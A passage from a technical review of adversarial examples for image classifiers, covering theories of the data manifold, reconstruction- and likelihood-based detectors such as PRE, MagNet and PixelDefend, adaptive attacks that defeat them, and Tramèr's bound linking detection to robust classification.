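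In their example, the data are Gaussian, with variance 1 along x and one millionth along y. Changing the boundary's tilt from 9° to 81° reclassifies only 0.2% of the points. The distance from the point (1, 0) to the boundary is the cosine of the tilt, so it falls from 0.99 to 0.16, and the shortest path across the boundary is then almost entirely along y. By the same formulas, a tilt of 89° would reduce the distance to 0.017 and reclassify about 1.8% of the points.

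If the data don't vary along y, tilting the boundary doesn't change how any of them are classified, so no test on ordinary data could reveal the tilt. Tanay and Griffin's mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and not all of those have the problem. They trained one on images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was either all black or all white. It learned to ignore the noise, and moving an image to the classifier's boundary turned the right half grey, which a person would also place between the classes. In further experiments with linear classifiers, strong adversarial examples appeared when regularisation, the penalty that discourages overfitting, was too weak.

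### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a related account for deep networks. If clusters of red and blue points lie on a flat sheet halfway up a cube, a classifier could separate the colours with vertical walls. Shamir and colleagues argue that training instead pulls the boundary down until it lies almost flat against the sheet, then presses shallow dimples into it so that it passes just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones. A tiny vertical step off the sheet then crosses the boundary. The step looks like noise because it doesn't point towards real images of the other class.

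Small networks trained on a line in the plane, and on a plane in three dimensions, did develop boundaries like this. Nobody can plot an image classifier's boundary this way, so Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary during training. This distance fell quickly at first and then fluctuated, as the model predicts, but it was already small before training began.

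They also used autoencoders to approximate the manifold and compared the direction of PGD perturbations with it. The third and fourth columns below give the length of a step divided by the length of its component along the manifold, so a higher number means a step closer to perpendicular. The last column compares the average distance needed for an attack restricted to the manifold with that for an unrestricted attack.

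| Dataset | Dimensions of the surface and the space | Random step | PGD step | Distance needed on the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.68 | 3.64 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3072 | 4.9 | 5.59 | 6.23 times |
| ImageNet | 3584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.70 times |

All three attacks move inputs mostly off the data manifold, but random noise would too. On MNIST and ImageNet, PGD steps point along the manifold more than random steps do. Only the CIFAR-10 classifier seems to have any special sensitivity to off-manifold directions, and the difference is small.

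The last column adds less evidence than it seems to. If a classifier's score is roughly linear over such short distances, an attack that follows the surface has to go further by the ratio of the gradient's length to its on-surface part. That ratio is the fourth column, and it is close to the fifth. A linear classifier with no dimples at all would therefore give much the same results. (This comparison uses the paper's figures and isn't a published critique.)

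The learned surfaces are also crude. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between a test image and its autoencoded version was 7.88, while PGD needed to move an image only about 0.30. The paper also reports a mean squared error of 0.0001. If that is averaged over pixel values, the distance would be only 0.55, which is still almost twice the size of the attack. The directions could still be about right, because they depend on the surface's slope and not its exact position.

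A newer measurement casts some doubt on the idea that the boundary stays especially close to the images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares how far different images are from the region that a classifier confidently labels "truck". Photographs of other things were only slightly closer to it than images of random pixels, and the two distances were strongly correlated across models. If training had placed the boundary close to the photographs, one might expect a larger difference. The comparison isn't decisive, because the region of confident answers begins some way beyond the boundary.

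The main rival account comes from a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered each training image until a classifier put it in a chosen wrong class, labelled it with that class, and trained a new classifier only on these mislabelled images. The new classifier still classified many ordinary test images correctly. They attribute this to faint patterns in the alterations that help predict a photograph's class. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they argue that training on adversarial examples without such patterns would not produce a classifier that works on real images.

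Shamir and colleagues explain the result differently. In their account, the new boundary first clings to the altered images, which all lie slightly off the manifold, and then dimples back towards the old boundary's position. They regard the two accounts as compatible and associate Ilyas's faint patterns with off-manifold directions. This association can't be entirely right, because a pattern that helps to predict the class of real photographs has to vary among them, so it can't be perpendicular to the manifold everywhere. The dimpled manifold model also doesn't explain why an adversarial example made for one classifier often fools others.

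### The likelihood of attacked images

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tested in *PixelDefend* whether adversarial images are improbable under a model of clean ones. They trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked a classifier that was 92% accurate, changing each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. The PixelCNN typically gave the adversarial images likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than those of clean ones, although it had no information about the classifier or the attacks.

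To turn this into a test, they ranked each new image among the N training images. If T training images have a likelihood no higher than the new image's, its p-value is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

If 499 of 50,000 training images are at least as unlikely as a new image, the new image's p-value is 1%. Low p-values were good at detecting images made with PGD and a single-step gradient attack, but less good at detecting those made with CW and DeepFool, which search for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

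Song and colleagues also ran a control that most work on this question lacks. They added random noise, with the same limit of 8 levels, to the test images. The PixelCNN gave more than 4.5 bits per dimension, meaning a low likelihood, to 175 of the 10,000 clean images and 9,874 of the noisy ones. Yet the classifier's accuracy fell only from 92.0% on the clean images to 87.3% on the noisy ones, so a low likelihood can't be what makes an image adversarial.

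They reply that resistance to noise is a property of current networks that the data don't guarantee. They describe a classifier that matches the original except that it outputs a random label whenever an image exceeds 4.5 bits per dimension. They estimate it would be about 90.6% accurate on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones. This shows that good accuracy on ordinary images doesn't guarantee accuracy on other images. It doesn't explain why real classifiers remain accurate under noise but fail on attacks of the same size.

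Likelihood also does not measure distance from the manifold, since fine noise lowers it simply by making pixels less predictable. Song and colleagues found changes harder to detect when they raised the likelihood, so an attack that left an image smoother could escape the test. They also used the PixelCNN to repair attacked images, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later reduced this defence's accuracy to 9%.

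### Distance from a known manifold

Nobody knows the true manifold of real photographs, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset with a known manifold. Their FONTS dataset contains images of the letters A to J in 1000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Six numbers determine each possible image of a given letter in a given typeface, so these images lie on a surface of at most six dimensions in the 784-dimensional space of 28 × 28 pixel images.

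In one experiment, researchers attacked classifiers with PGD and then searched the transformations of the same letter and typeface for the one closest to each attacked image. This was almost always the original image, so the distance from the manifold was about the same as the length of the perturbation. The attack had therefore moved the image almost straight off the manifold.

They repeated the test on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. They approximated the surface around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours, and the adversarial example's distance from this space again nearly matched the length of the perturbation. The approximation is rough, but agreement with the FONTS result makes it more believable.

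Stutz and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that ordinary attacks leave the manifold. They didn't measure random noise of the same size, so their result doesn't show that only attacks do this. By the k/n rule, a random step from a six-dimensional surface in 784 dimensions has over 99% of its length perpendicular to the surface, and a step from a 50-dimensional surface has about 97%. The result is also easier to get with letters on a plain background than with photographs, because changing any background pixel that is always black takes an image off the manifold.

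### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues then looked for adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. They define one as an altered image that the classifier gets wrong even though its original class is still the most probable under the true data distribution. The second condition is needed because moving along the manifold can turn a 5 into a real 6, which the classifier would be correct to label "6".

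On FONTS they could adjust the transformation directly. For other datasets they trained a separate generator for each class, much as *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) models each class as its own low-dimensional surface. The attack has three steps:

1. An encoder turns the image x into a short latent vector z.
2. The attack searches for a shift ζ, with no coordinate larger than 0.3, that makes the classifier's error on the decoded image dec(z + ζ) as large as possible.
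3. The decoded image is the adversarial example.

The search covers only the generator's outputs, so any adversarial example it finds lies on the learned manifold. These examples were considerably harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and the changes made visual sense, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. On celebrity faces, most of the results looked unrealistic because the generators were poor.

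When Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 images to 40,000, the classifier's test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning inputs from the data distribution that the classifier gets wrong.

An off-manifold detector has no basis for flagging such an input. An 8 without its tail is a normal 8, and a detector that flagged it would also have to flag similar unaltered digits. Only a better classifier can fix this kind of error. Osada and colleagues leave on-manifold examples out of their study and say that PRE would have difficulty detecting one with a typical latent vector.

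### The concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed that on-manifold errors can be close to almost every input even when the classifier is extremely accurate. They trained a network to classify points by which of two spheres they lay on, in 500 dimensions and with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD, returning each point to its sphere after every step. This found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

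One of their simpler networks shows how this can happen. It computes Σ αᵢzᵢ², where the zᵢ are the point's coordinates after a rotation, and classifies the point as "inner sphere" if the total is below 1. It classifies every point correctly only if each αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. At a typical point on the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is around 1/500, so the total is close to the average αᵢ, and values that are too high or too low cancel out. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random samples, even though most of its αᵢ were out of range. But if a point on the inner sphere has all its length along a coordinate where αᵢ = 1.2, the total is 1.2 and the network misclassifies it. That point is exactly on the manifold, but random sampling would almost never produce it.

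Gilmer and colleagues also proved a bound that holds for any classifier on this dataset. If it gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only raises it to about 0.23. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies close to its equator, so even a small cap around one pole has to extend almost that far to hold 1% of the area. On this dataset, then, most errors are a small step from some correctly classified point, and Gilmer and colleagues see no hope of finding a feature that distinguishes adversarial examples from other errors.

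The spheres are a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold, but they are a poor model of photographs. Each sphere is a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space, so only one direction is perpendicular to it, and a random step stays almost entirely along the surface. A 30-dimensional surface in 3072 dimensions has 3042 perpendicular directions, so a random step points almost entirely off it. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same kind of network on spheres in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors.

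They also checked whether a similar bound could explain adversarial examples on MNIST. They constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but was, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so its error rate alone doesn't force them to be that close. Even on the spheres, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a classifier with almost no errors, including on adversarial inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, concludes that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

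### Attacks and repairs that use generative models

An attacker can also use a flow to make perturbations look more like data. *AdvFlow* (2020) describes such an attack, which needs no access to the classifier's internals. It uses a flow trained on clean images to model where adversarial examples might lie around a given image. The resulting perturbations have the structure of the data instead of resembling added noise, which makes them harder to catch for detectors that expect adversarial examples to come from a different distribution. This doesn't prove that the adversarial examples lie on the data manifold, since an ordinary flow covers the whole space. It does show that PGD perturbations look noisy because of the attack method, and that adversarial examples don't have to look that way.

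Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, offer another way to look for off-manifold changes. Diffusion purification adds noise to a suspicious image and has the model remove it, in the hope of returning the image to the manifold. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that purified images end up farther from the clean originals than the attack was allowed to move them, so purification does not simply undo the attack. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their distance from the clean image was roughly four or five times the attack's budget in L2 and 10 or 26 times the budget in L∞.

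Since the attacked image is at most one budget from the clean one, purification must have moved it by at least three or four budgets. Removing the attack can't account for most of that movement, which probably comes from fine detail that the added noise erased and the model then redrew differently. The purified image may well be on the manifold, but at another point, so the distance between an image and its purified version is a poor measure of how far the original image was from the manifold.

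### Which attacks can an off-manifold test catch?

The evidence supports the claim that small, unrestricted attacks such as PGD and CW on normally trained classifiers produce examples off the data manifold. They leave the manifold because most directions lead off it and ordinary training does not stop the classifier from reacting to changes in those directions. Detecting these examples still requires a model of the manifold accurate to within the size of the perturbation, and a way to avoid flagging harmless noise of the same size.

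The claim is weaker for classifiers that have undergone adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) found that stronger adversarial training left adversarial examples closer to their projections onto the image manifold. It conjectures that this training removes the tilt that Tanay and Griffin described, so that the gradient points along the manifold instead of off it. Shamir and colleagues predict a similar effect, since deeper dimples make the off-manifold route longer. The attacks that still succeed against these classifiers may therefore be harder for an off-manifold detector to catch.

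The reconstruction-error test can't catch attacks that stay on the manifold. These attacks require larger changes, averaging 1.87 on Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with about 0.30 for unrestricted PGD. A benchmark with a budget of 0.43 would therefore exclude most of them. But a real attacker isn't bound by that budget and only needs an image that people accept as ordinary, which an image on the manifold is by definition.

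## Does detection survive an attacker who knows the detector?

An adaptive attack tries to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's score below the threshold. None of the PRE tests included one. Many different small changes can fool a classifier, and PGD finds only some of them, so an attacker can search the rest for one that also evades the detector.

Ready-made attacks can even make a detector look better as the attacker gets stronger. PRE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 92.23% for PGD with a budget of 2/256 and 99.93% with a budget of 8/256. But an attacker who may change pixels by 8/256 may also change them by only 2/256, which already fooled the classifier on 94% of images. So PRE can't be safer at the larger budget. Its score is higher only because PGD tends to use its whole budget. An attacker trying to avoid detection would do better to keep the change small.

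### MagNet and its defeat

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), an early detector based on reconstruction error, had already shown how much this matters. It uses autoencoders trained only on normal images. One part rejects an image if the autoencoder rebuilds it badly. Another part, the reformer, passes the remaining images through an autoencoder to pull them back towards the data manifold, then sends the result to the classifier. On MNIST, the protected classifier was right on more than 99% of the adversarial images from nine of ten standard attacks.

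Meng and Chen also tested an attacker who knew the reformer's parameters, and all of that attacker's adversarial images succeeded. They argued that no defence could easily withstand such an attacker, and proposed training several autoencoders and choosing one at random for each use. Against an attacker who couldn't predict the choice, this raised accuracy from 0% to 80%.

Within the year, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) showed that keeping MagNet's parameters secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders as stand-ins for MagNet's and used them to attack it. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The average L2 change needed on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.30 to 0.45, which is about as far as PGD can move an image with a budget of 2/256.

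They also defeated APE-GAN, which uses a trained generator to project images back onto the manifold. The attacked images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the projection increased this to 5.8.

### Ten detectors, ten failures

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Six were much weaker than their inventors believed, even against a strong attack not designed to evade them. Adaptive attacks defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

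Several of these detectors relied on ideas that also appear in work on flows:

- **Density.** One detector estimated how common an image's features were among training images of the same class. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images had a higher estimated density than their originals 80% of the time.
- **A low-dimensional surface.** Principal component analysis finds the flat surface that best fits the data. Projecting digits onto it before classifying them made a convolutional network no more robust.
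- **Off-manifold directions.** Another detector looked for unusual activity in the last principal components. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels of digits are nearly always black and ordinary attacks change them. CIFAR-10 has no such border, and the detector found no difference there.

Dropout uncertainty, one of the rivals in the PRE tests, did best. It caught 95% of ordinary CW images on CIFAR-10. The first adaptive attack alone would have made it look fairly secure, because the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. A better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time. The average change on CIFAR-10 had to be about five times as large, but Carlini and Wagner judged it still imperceptible.

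They recommend testing detectors on datasets beyond MNIST with strong attacks, including ones aimed at the detector, and reporting the share of attacks caught at a 1% false alarm rate. Osada and colleagues used a strong attack and three harder datasets, but they didn't test an attack aimed at the detector or report that share.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Most attacks follow a gradient, so a defence can seem strong only because its gradient is useless to the attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found this problem in seven of nine recent defences, and its attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. PixelDefend was one of the six, with 9% accuracy under perturbations of up to about 8/255.

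The attack only partly defeated Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generator before classifying it. It succeeded on 45% of MNIST images. Defense-GAN's imperfect search for the nearest generated image made the attack harder, but even a perfect search would not have made the classifier safe, because the generator's own outputs included adversarial examples.

By 2020, many researchers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but the attacks were often weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) defeated thirteen defences whose inventors had attempted adaptive tests. One of the thirteen was pairwise log-odds, another rival in the PRE tests. The paper's main advice is that testers can't automate this work, because they have to understand why a defence might fail and tune the attack to that weakness rather than just run more standard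 attacks.

### Robust detection implies robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a way to check a detection claim without running an attack. A classifier that can reject inputs is robust on an image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the right class or rejects the input. Tramèr proves that such a classifier can be converted into one that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

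The new classifier works as follows:

1. If the original system accepts the input, return its answer.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for something it accepts, and return the answer for that.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the original system accepts x̂, its answer is right, because it never gives a wrong answer within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search will still find an input it accepts, because it accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x̂. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the answer is again right.

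Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose we send each bit three times, as 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two wrong bits, because two errors can't turn one codeword into the other, but it can correct only one, by majority vote.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, though this detector may reject some ordinary images.

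The search in step 2 is far too slow to use with a neural network, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. If a very slow robust classifier were easy to build, a strong detection claim would be unsurprising. Tramèr can't rule this out, but points out that nobody knows how to gain robustness by letting a classifier run for longer. Training data seem to be the bottleneck, since adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but has difficulty with new ones. The construction uses no extra training data.

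### Checking published claims

To apply the theorem, Tramèr first converts each paper's results into a robust accuracy:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − false alarm rate − miss rate − classifier's ordinary error rate

The next step is to compare this figure with the best known classifier at half the distance. The results in 12 of the 14 detection papers implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. The table includes two detectors that PRE was tested against, feature squeezing and pairwise log-odds, and others by Miller and colleagues (2019) and Raghuram and colleagues (2021).

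| Detector | Dataset | Distance ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Pairwise log-odds | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks. Raghuram and colleagues used adaptive attacks, but they also reported good detection on MNIST at an L2 distance of 8.9, which is greater than the average distance from a digit image to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change an image that much could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector should flag.

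The pairwise log-odds detector passed the check even though adaptive attacks had already defeated it, so passing doesn't show that a detector is robust. The classifiers in the comparison date from about 2021 or earlier, so newer ones may have closed some of the smaller gaps.

Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, closely match the factor of two. One certified classifier has a robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations up to 4/255, and a certified detector reaches 37% for perturbations up to twice that size, 8/255.

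The same check works on PRE, though the calculation below isn't a published critique. Tramèr left out papers that reported only an AUROC, because a single AUROC usually says too little about the error rates. But when it is very close to 100%, it does give a useful limit. At the best threshold,

false alarm rate + miss rate ≤ √(2 × (1 − AUROC))

For PRE on the stronger PGD images, the AUROC is 0.9993, so the two rates add up to at most 3.7%. The classifier's ordinary error rate is 4.1%. If PRE did this well against every attack with a budget of 8/256, its robust accuracy would be at least 92%, which would imply that a slow classifier with 92% robust accuracy at 4/256 exists. The best classifier Tramèr lists reaches about 79% at almost the same distance. Osada and colleagues don't claim robustness against every attack, and this gap is a good reason not to infer it from their results.

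### What would an attacker have to do to evade PRE?

To evade PRE, an attacker only needs a low score, which requires a latent norm near √d and an accurate round trip. The image may not have to be both on the manifold and typical in latent space, the case that Osada and colleagues concede would be difficult, because PRE measures neither distance from the manifold nor typicality in full.

Ordinary CW images already meet the first condition, so only the round-trip error can reveal them. For images with unusual norms, the penalty depends smoothly on the length of the latent vector, so an attacker can follow its gradient in the ordinary way.

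Nobody has shown that an attacker can lower the round-trip error while fooling the classifier. But Glow reconstructed house numbers accurately, which shows that an image can have a low error without resembling the training data. An accurate round trip is therefore weak evidence that an input is normal, though this doesn't mean that a well-reconstructed adversarial image exists near every photograph.

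### Provoked false alarms

An attacker may also want to make a detector reject good inputs. If enough of them set off alarms, the operator may raise the threshold or stop checking, and real attacks then get through more easily.

Behrmann and colleagues showed that a flow's round-trip error can be vulnerable to this kind of attack. They trained flows on celebrity faces stored with 32 levels per colour value. During training, they added random noise smaller than one level to each value, a standard step that turns whole numbers into a continuous range. This gives a range of inputs around each training image, all equally valid as training data. They then searched this range for inputs that the flow reconstructed badly.

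For both affine flows tested, the search found inputs that looked the same as the originals but whose reconstructions contained undefined values. One of these flows restricted its scale factors in the same way as the Glow that PRE uses, so that restriction doesn't prevent the attack.

How serious this is depends on whether the detector rounds its input. The search could change each colour value by at most half a level, or about 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. Rounding the input to the 32 levels used in training removes most or all of that change. A detector that accepts finer values, or receives them from another program, lacks this protection. The experiment only tried to raise the error, so it gives no direct evidence that an attacker could lower the error of an adversarial image enough to evade detection.

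The Residual Flow in the same experiment didn't explode. Its only visible errors disappear when the inverse runs to convergence. The comparison slightly favours the Residual Flow, because memory limits restricted the search to a five-pass inverse. A flow of this kind would probably resist provoked explosions, but its round-trip error is a poor detection score even without an attacker, as its low errors on pure noise showed.

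### Can an attacker follow the gradient of a rounding error?

In exact arithmetic, a flow's round-trip error is zero everywhere, so its gradient is zero too. For example, if a one-number flow f divides by 10 and its inverse multiplies by 10, the derivative of x − f⁻¹(f(x)) is 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0. The software that computes gradients for neural networks uses the same rules of calculus and does not account for the small jumps caused by rounding. For a stable flow, it therefore gives an attacker almost no useful gradient, regardless of how the actual error varies between inputs.

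Where the inverse is unstable, the reconstruction drifts away from the input. The software then evaluates the inverse's derivatives at slightly different points from the forward derivatives, so the two no longer cancel. This is probably why Behrmann and colleagues could use gradients to find bad reconstructions. The gradient seems to be most useful where the error is already growing, which would help an attacker who wants to cause a false alarm. It is an open question whether an attacker can also use it to change an image with a large error into one with a small error.

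Even if the detector's gradients don't help an attacker, this would be weak protection. PixelDefend's gradients were unhelpful too, and attackers got round this by approximating them. Attackers can also search by trial and error, or craft an input against a similar model and hope it works on the real one. Differences in rounding may not make this last approach unreliable. The exact pattern of rounding errors depends on the hardware and the number format, but the regions where the inverse magnifies them depend mainly on the flow's weights, so they should be in much the same places on another machine. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested.

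### Two studies of reconstruction detectors in 2026

The most recent evidence comes from detectors of AI-generated images. These detectors pass an image through a generator's encoder and decoder, or through its whole diffusion process and back. The generator usually rebuilds its own images more accurately than real photographs, so a low reconstruction error suggests that an image is generated. In a flow detector, by contrast, a high error suggests that an input is out-of-distribution or adversarial.

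Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked three such detectors:

- DIRE maps an image to noise and back through a diffusion model, and a trained classifier examines the pixel errors.
- LaRE² adds noise to a compressed version of the image and measures how well a diffusion model predicts that noise.
- AEROBLADE compares an image with its autoencoded version and applies a threshold.

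Each detector was tested on images from four generators, with 5000 real and 5000 generated images per generator. An attack with full knowledge of the detector and a perturbation budget of 8/255 cut accuracy to nearly 0% in all twelve cases. Guessing would give 50%, so the detectors were labelling real images as generated and generated ones as real. AEROBLADE has no trained classifier, so the attack must have raised reconstruction errors for generated images and lowered them for real ones.

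When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator behind its training data, the detectors' average accuracy was between 49% and 52%. The detectors put nearly every image in the same class, which makes them useless for telling images apart but doesn't let an attacker choose the class.

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, tested AEROBLADE and two newer detectors, HFI and RDD, which correct for how easy an image is to reconstruct. The attacks altered only generated images, raising their reconstruction errors so that they would pass as real. AUROC generally fell to 50% or lower at a perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255. An attack designed for one autoencoder also worked against others, and mild compression or blurring didn't remove the effect. The study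 used only 300 generated images and 100 real ones.

Both studies apply most directly to projection error. A flow that sets some latent coordinates to zero discards information, as an autoencoder does, and its error has an ordinary gradient even in exact arithmetic. An attacker who knows the flow could therefore probably use this gradient to raise or lower an image's error, though how much would depend on the flow.

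They apply less directly to rounding error. DIRE is the closest case because its path from image to noise is also reversible in theory, but its error, like a continuous flow's, comes mainly from the model's finite steps rather than rounding. The attack typically changed DIRE's error pattern by about 90% of its original size. Jiang and colleagues explain that the original errors are so small that a slight change to the image can swamp them. Glow's round-trip errors on familiar images are even smaller, so they should be easy to swamp. For a flow detector, though, swamping a small error with a larger one causes a false alarm. AEROBLADE's failure on real images is the only case here in which an attacker deliberately lowered a reconstruction error past a threshold.

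In both studies the attacker only had to fool the detector, whereas someone attacking PRE has to fool both the detector and a classifier with the same change to the input. Fooling both is harder, but Carlini and Wagner did it against MagNet and all ten detectors in their other study.

### The missing test and possible remedies

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of an attack designed to fool a classifier and a flow's reconstruction-error detector at once, whether the detector uses round-trip error or projection error. The closest test on flows concerns likelihood. In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019), Pope, Balaji and Feizi found that small changes to images could sharply lower the likelihood Glow and Real NVP assigned to familiar images, or raise the likelihood they assigned to unfamiliar ones. Training partly on attacked images made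 the flows more robust.

Adversarial training has had mixed results with reconstruction detectors. When Jiang and colleagues tried it on DIRE, accuracy under attack stayed between 0% and 3.4%. With LaRE², accuracy reached 90.3% on images from one generator but only 23% to 39% on the other three. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training can help only if the attack leaves enough of the original error pattern to learn from.

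Trying to remove the attack before running the detector also works poorly. Jiang and colleagues purified attacked images with a diffusion model, but detection accuracy mostly stayed near 50%. Purification also lowered accuracy on unattacked images to between 51% and 63%, because it erased the small differences the detectors rely on. A flow detector that scored purified images would face the same risk.

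Randomised defences have worked somewhat better. Randomness made dropout uncertainty the hardest of the ten detectors to evade, though Meng and Chen's random choice of autoencoder didn't protect MagNet. A defender could choose at random among several separately trained flows, so that an attacker would have to find an image that all of them reconstruct well. Each flow would also produce its own false alarms on normal images.

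A detector can also combine errors that respond differently to an attack. The full version of RDD also measures how well a diffusion model reconstructs the compressed image. In a test on 100 generated images, Demchenko and colleagues found that this second score became more accurate as the attack grew stronger, because the attack pushed the images away from what the diffusion model had learned. The combined score withstood the attacks better, especially the weaker of the two they tested, but neither attack was designed to fool the second score.

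## How do other reconstruction detectors and flows on learned features compare?

Networks that are not invertible can also reconstruct their input. Autoencoders and diffusion models discard part of the input and fill it back in, so their reconstruction error, like a flow's projection error, would remain even in exact arithmetic. Researchers have also used flows to model the features that a pretrained network extracts from an image, instead of its pixels.

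### Autoencoders and their blind spots

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses the input to a short list of numbers called the bottleneck, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from that list. It is trained to reconstruct normal data accurately. The bottleneck is too short to hold everything about an image, so the encoder should keep only what it needs to describe normal images, and the decoder should reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly.

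The length of an autoencoder's latent code is hard to choose. If it is too short, even normal images reconstruct badly, and if it is too long, the network can learn to copy any input. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, suggest that this need for tuning is why reconstruction attracted less attention than likelihood.

Compressing inputs to a very short list of numbers does not guarantee that anomalies will be reconstructed badly, as Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. Their simplest case is principal component analysis. Suppose normal data lie near the diagonal between (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and the model keeps only the position along the diagonal. The ordinary point (1.2, 0.8) is reconstructed as (1, 1), an error of 0.28, while the point (100, 100), which is far from the data,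 is reconstructed exactly. They prove that any linear autoencoder has this problem. ReLU networks can have it too, because far enough outside the data no unit switches on or off, so the network becomes linear there.

They then trained an autoencoder with a two-number bottleneck on the digits 4, 5 and 7, and decoded a pair of numbers from outside the region that the training digits occupied. The resulting image shared some strokes with the digits but resembled none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47.

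Whether such regions appeared depended on the digits and the random seed, and some regions vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. A developer who has only normal data can't tell from a low training error whether an autoencoder has them. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for them deliberately, for instance with PGD in the bottleneck space.

Projection error also misses out-of-distribution inputs that lie on the learned surface. It is zero everywhere on that surface, even far from the training data, so a detector needs a separate check on u.

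Reconstruction error can also fail on simple images. In *READ*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2023) sorted anomalies for a CIFAR-10 autoencoder by compressed size, a measure of complexity. Images simpler than nearly all of CIFAR-10, such as house numbers, tended to reconstruct better than CIFAR-10 images, and those of similar complexity reconstructed about equally well. Only the more complex ones reconstructed worse, as reconstruction detectors assume all anomalies will. READ therefore passes both the image and its reconstruction through a classifier and compares their features instead of their pixels. It adds the distance to the nearest class, and halves the reconstruction term for any image whose compressed size falls in the middle 90% of the training range. Serrà and colleagues' correction to likelihood also includes complexity directly in the score.

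Reconstruction error can still work well when anomalies are not simpler than normal data. In *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) trained a variational autoencoder on target-free radar echoes from the sea. At the same false-alarm rate, its reconstruction error detected more targets than classical radar detectors, in simulations and on real recordings. A target adds a signal to the background, which may be why the likelihood paradox does not appear here.

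### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the computer mixes an image x with Gaussian noise ε,

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, and the network learns to estimate the noise. Subtracting that estimate gives back an approximate image.

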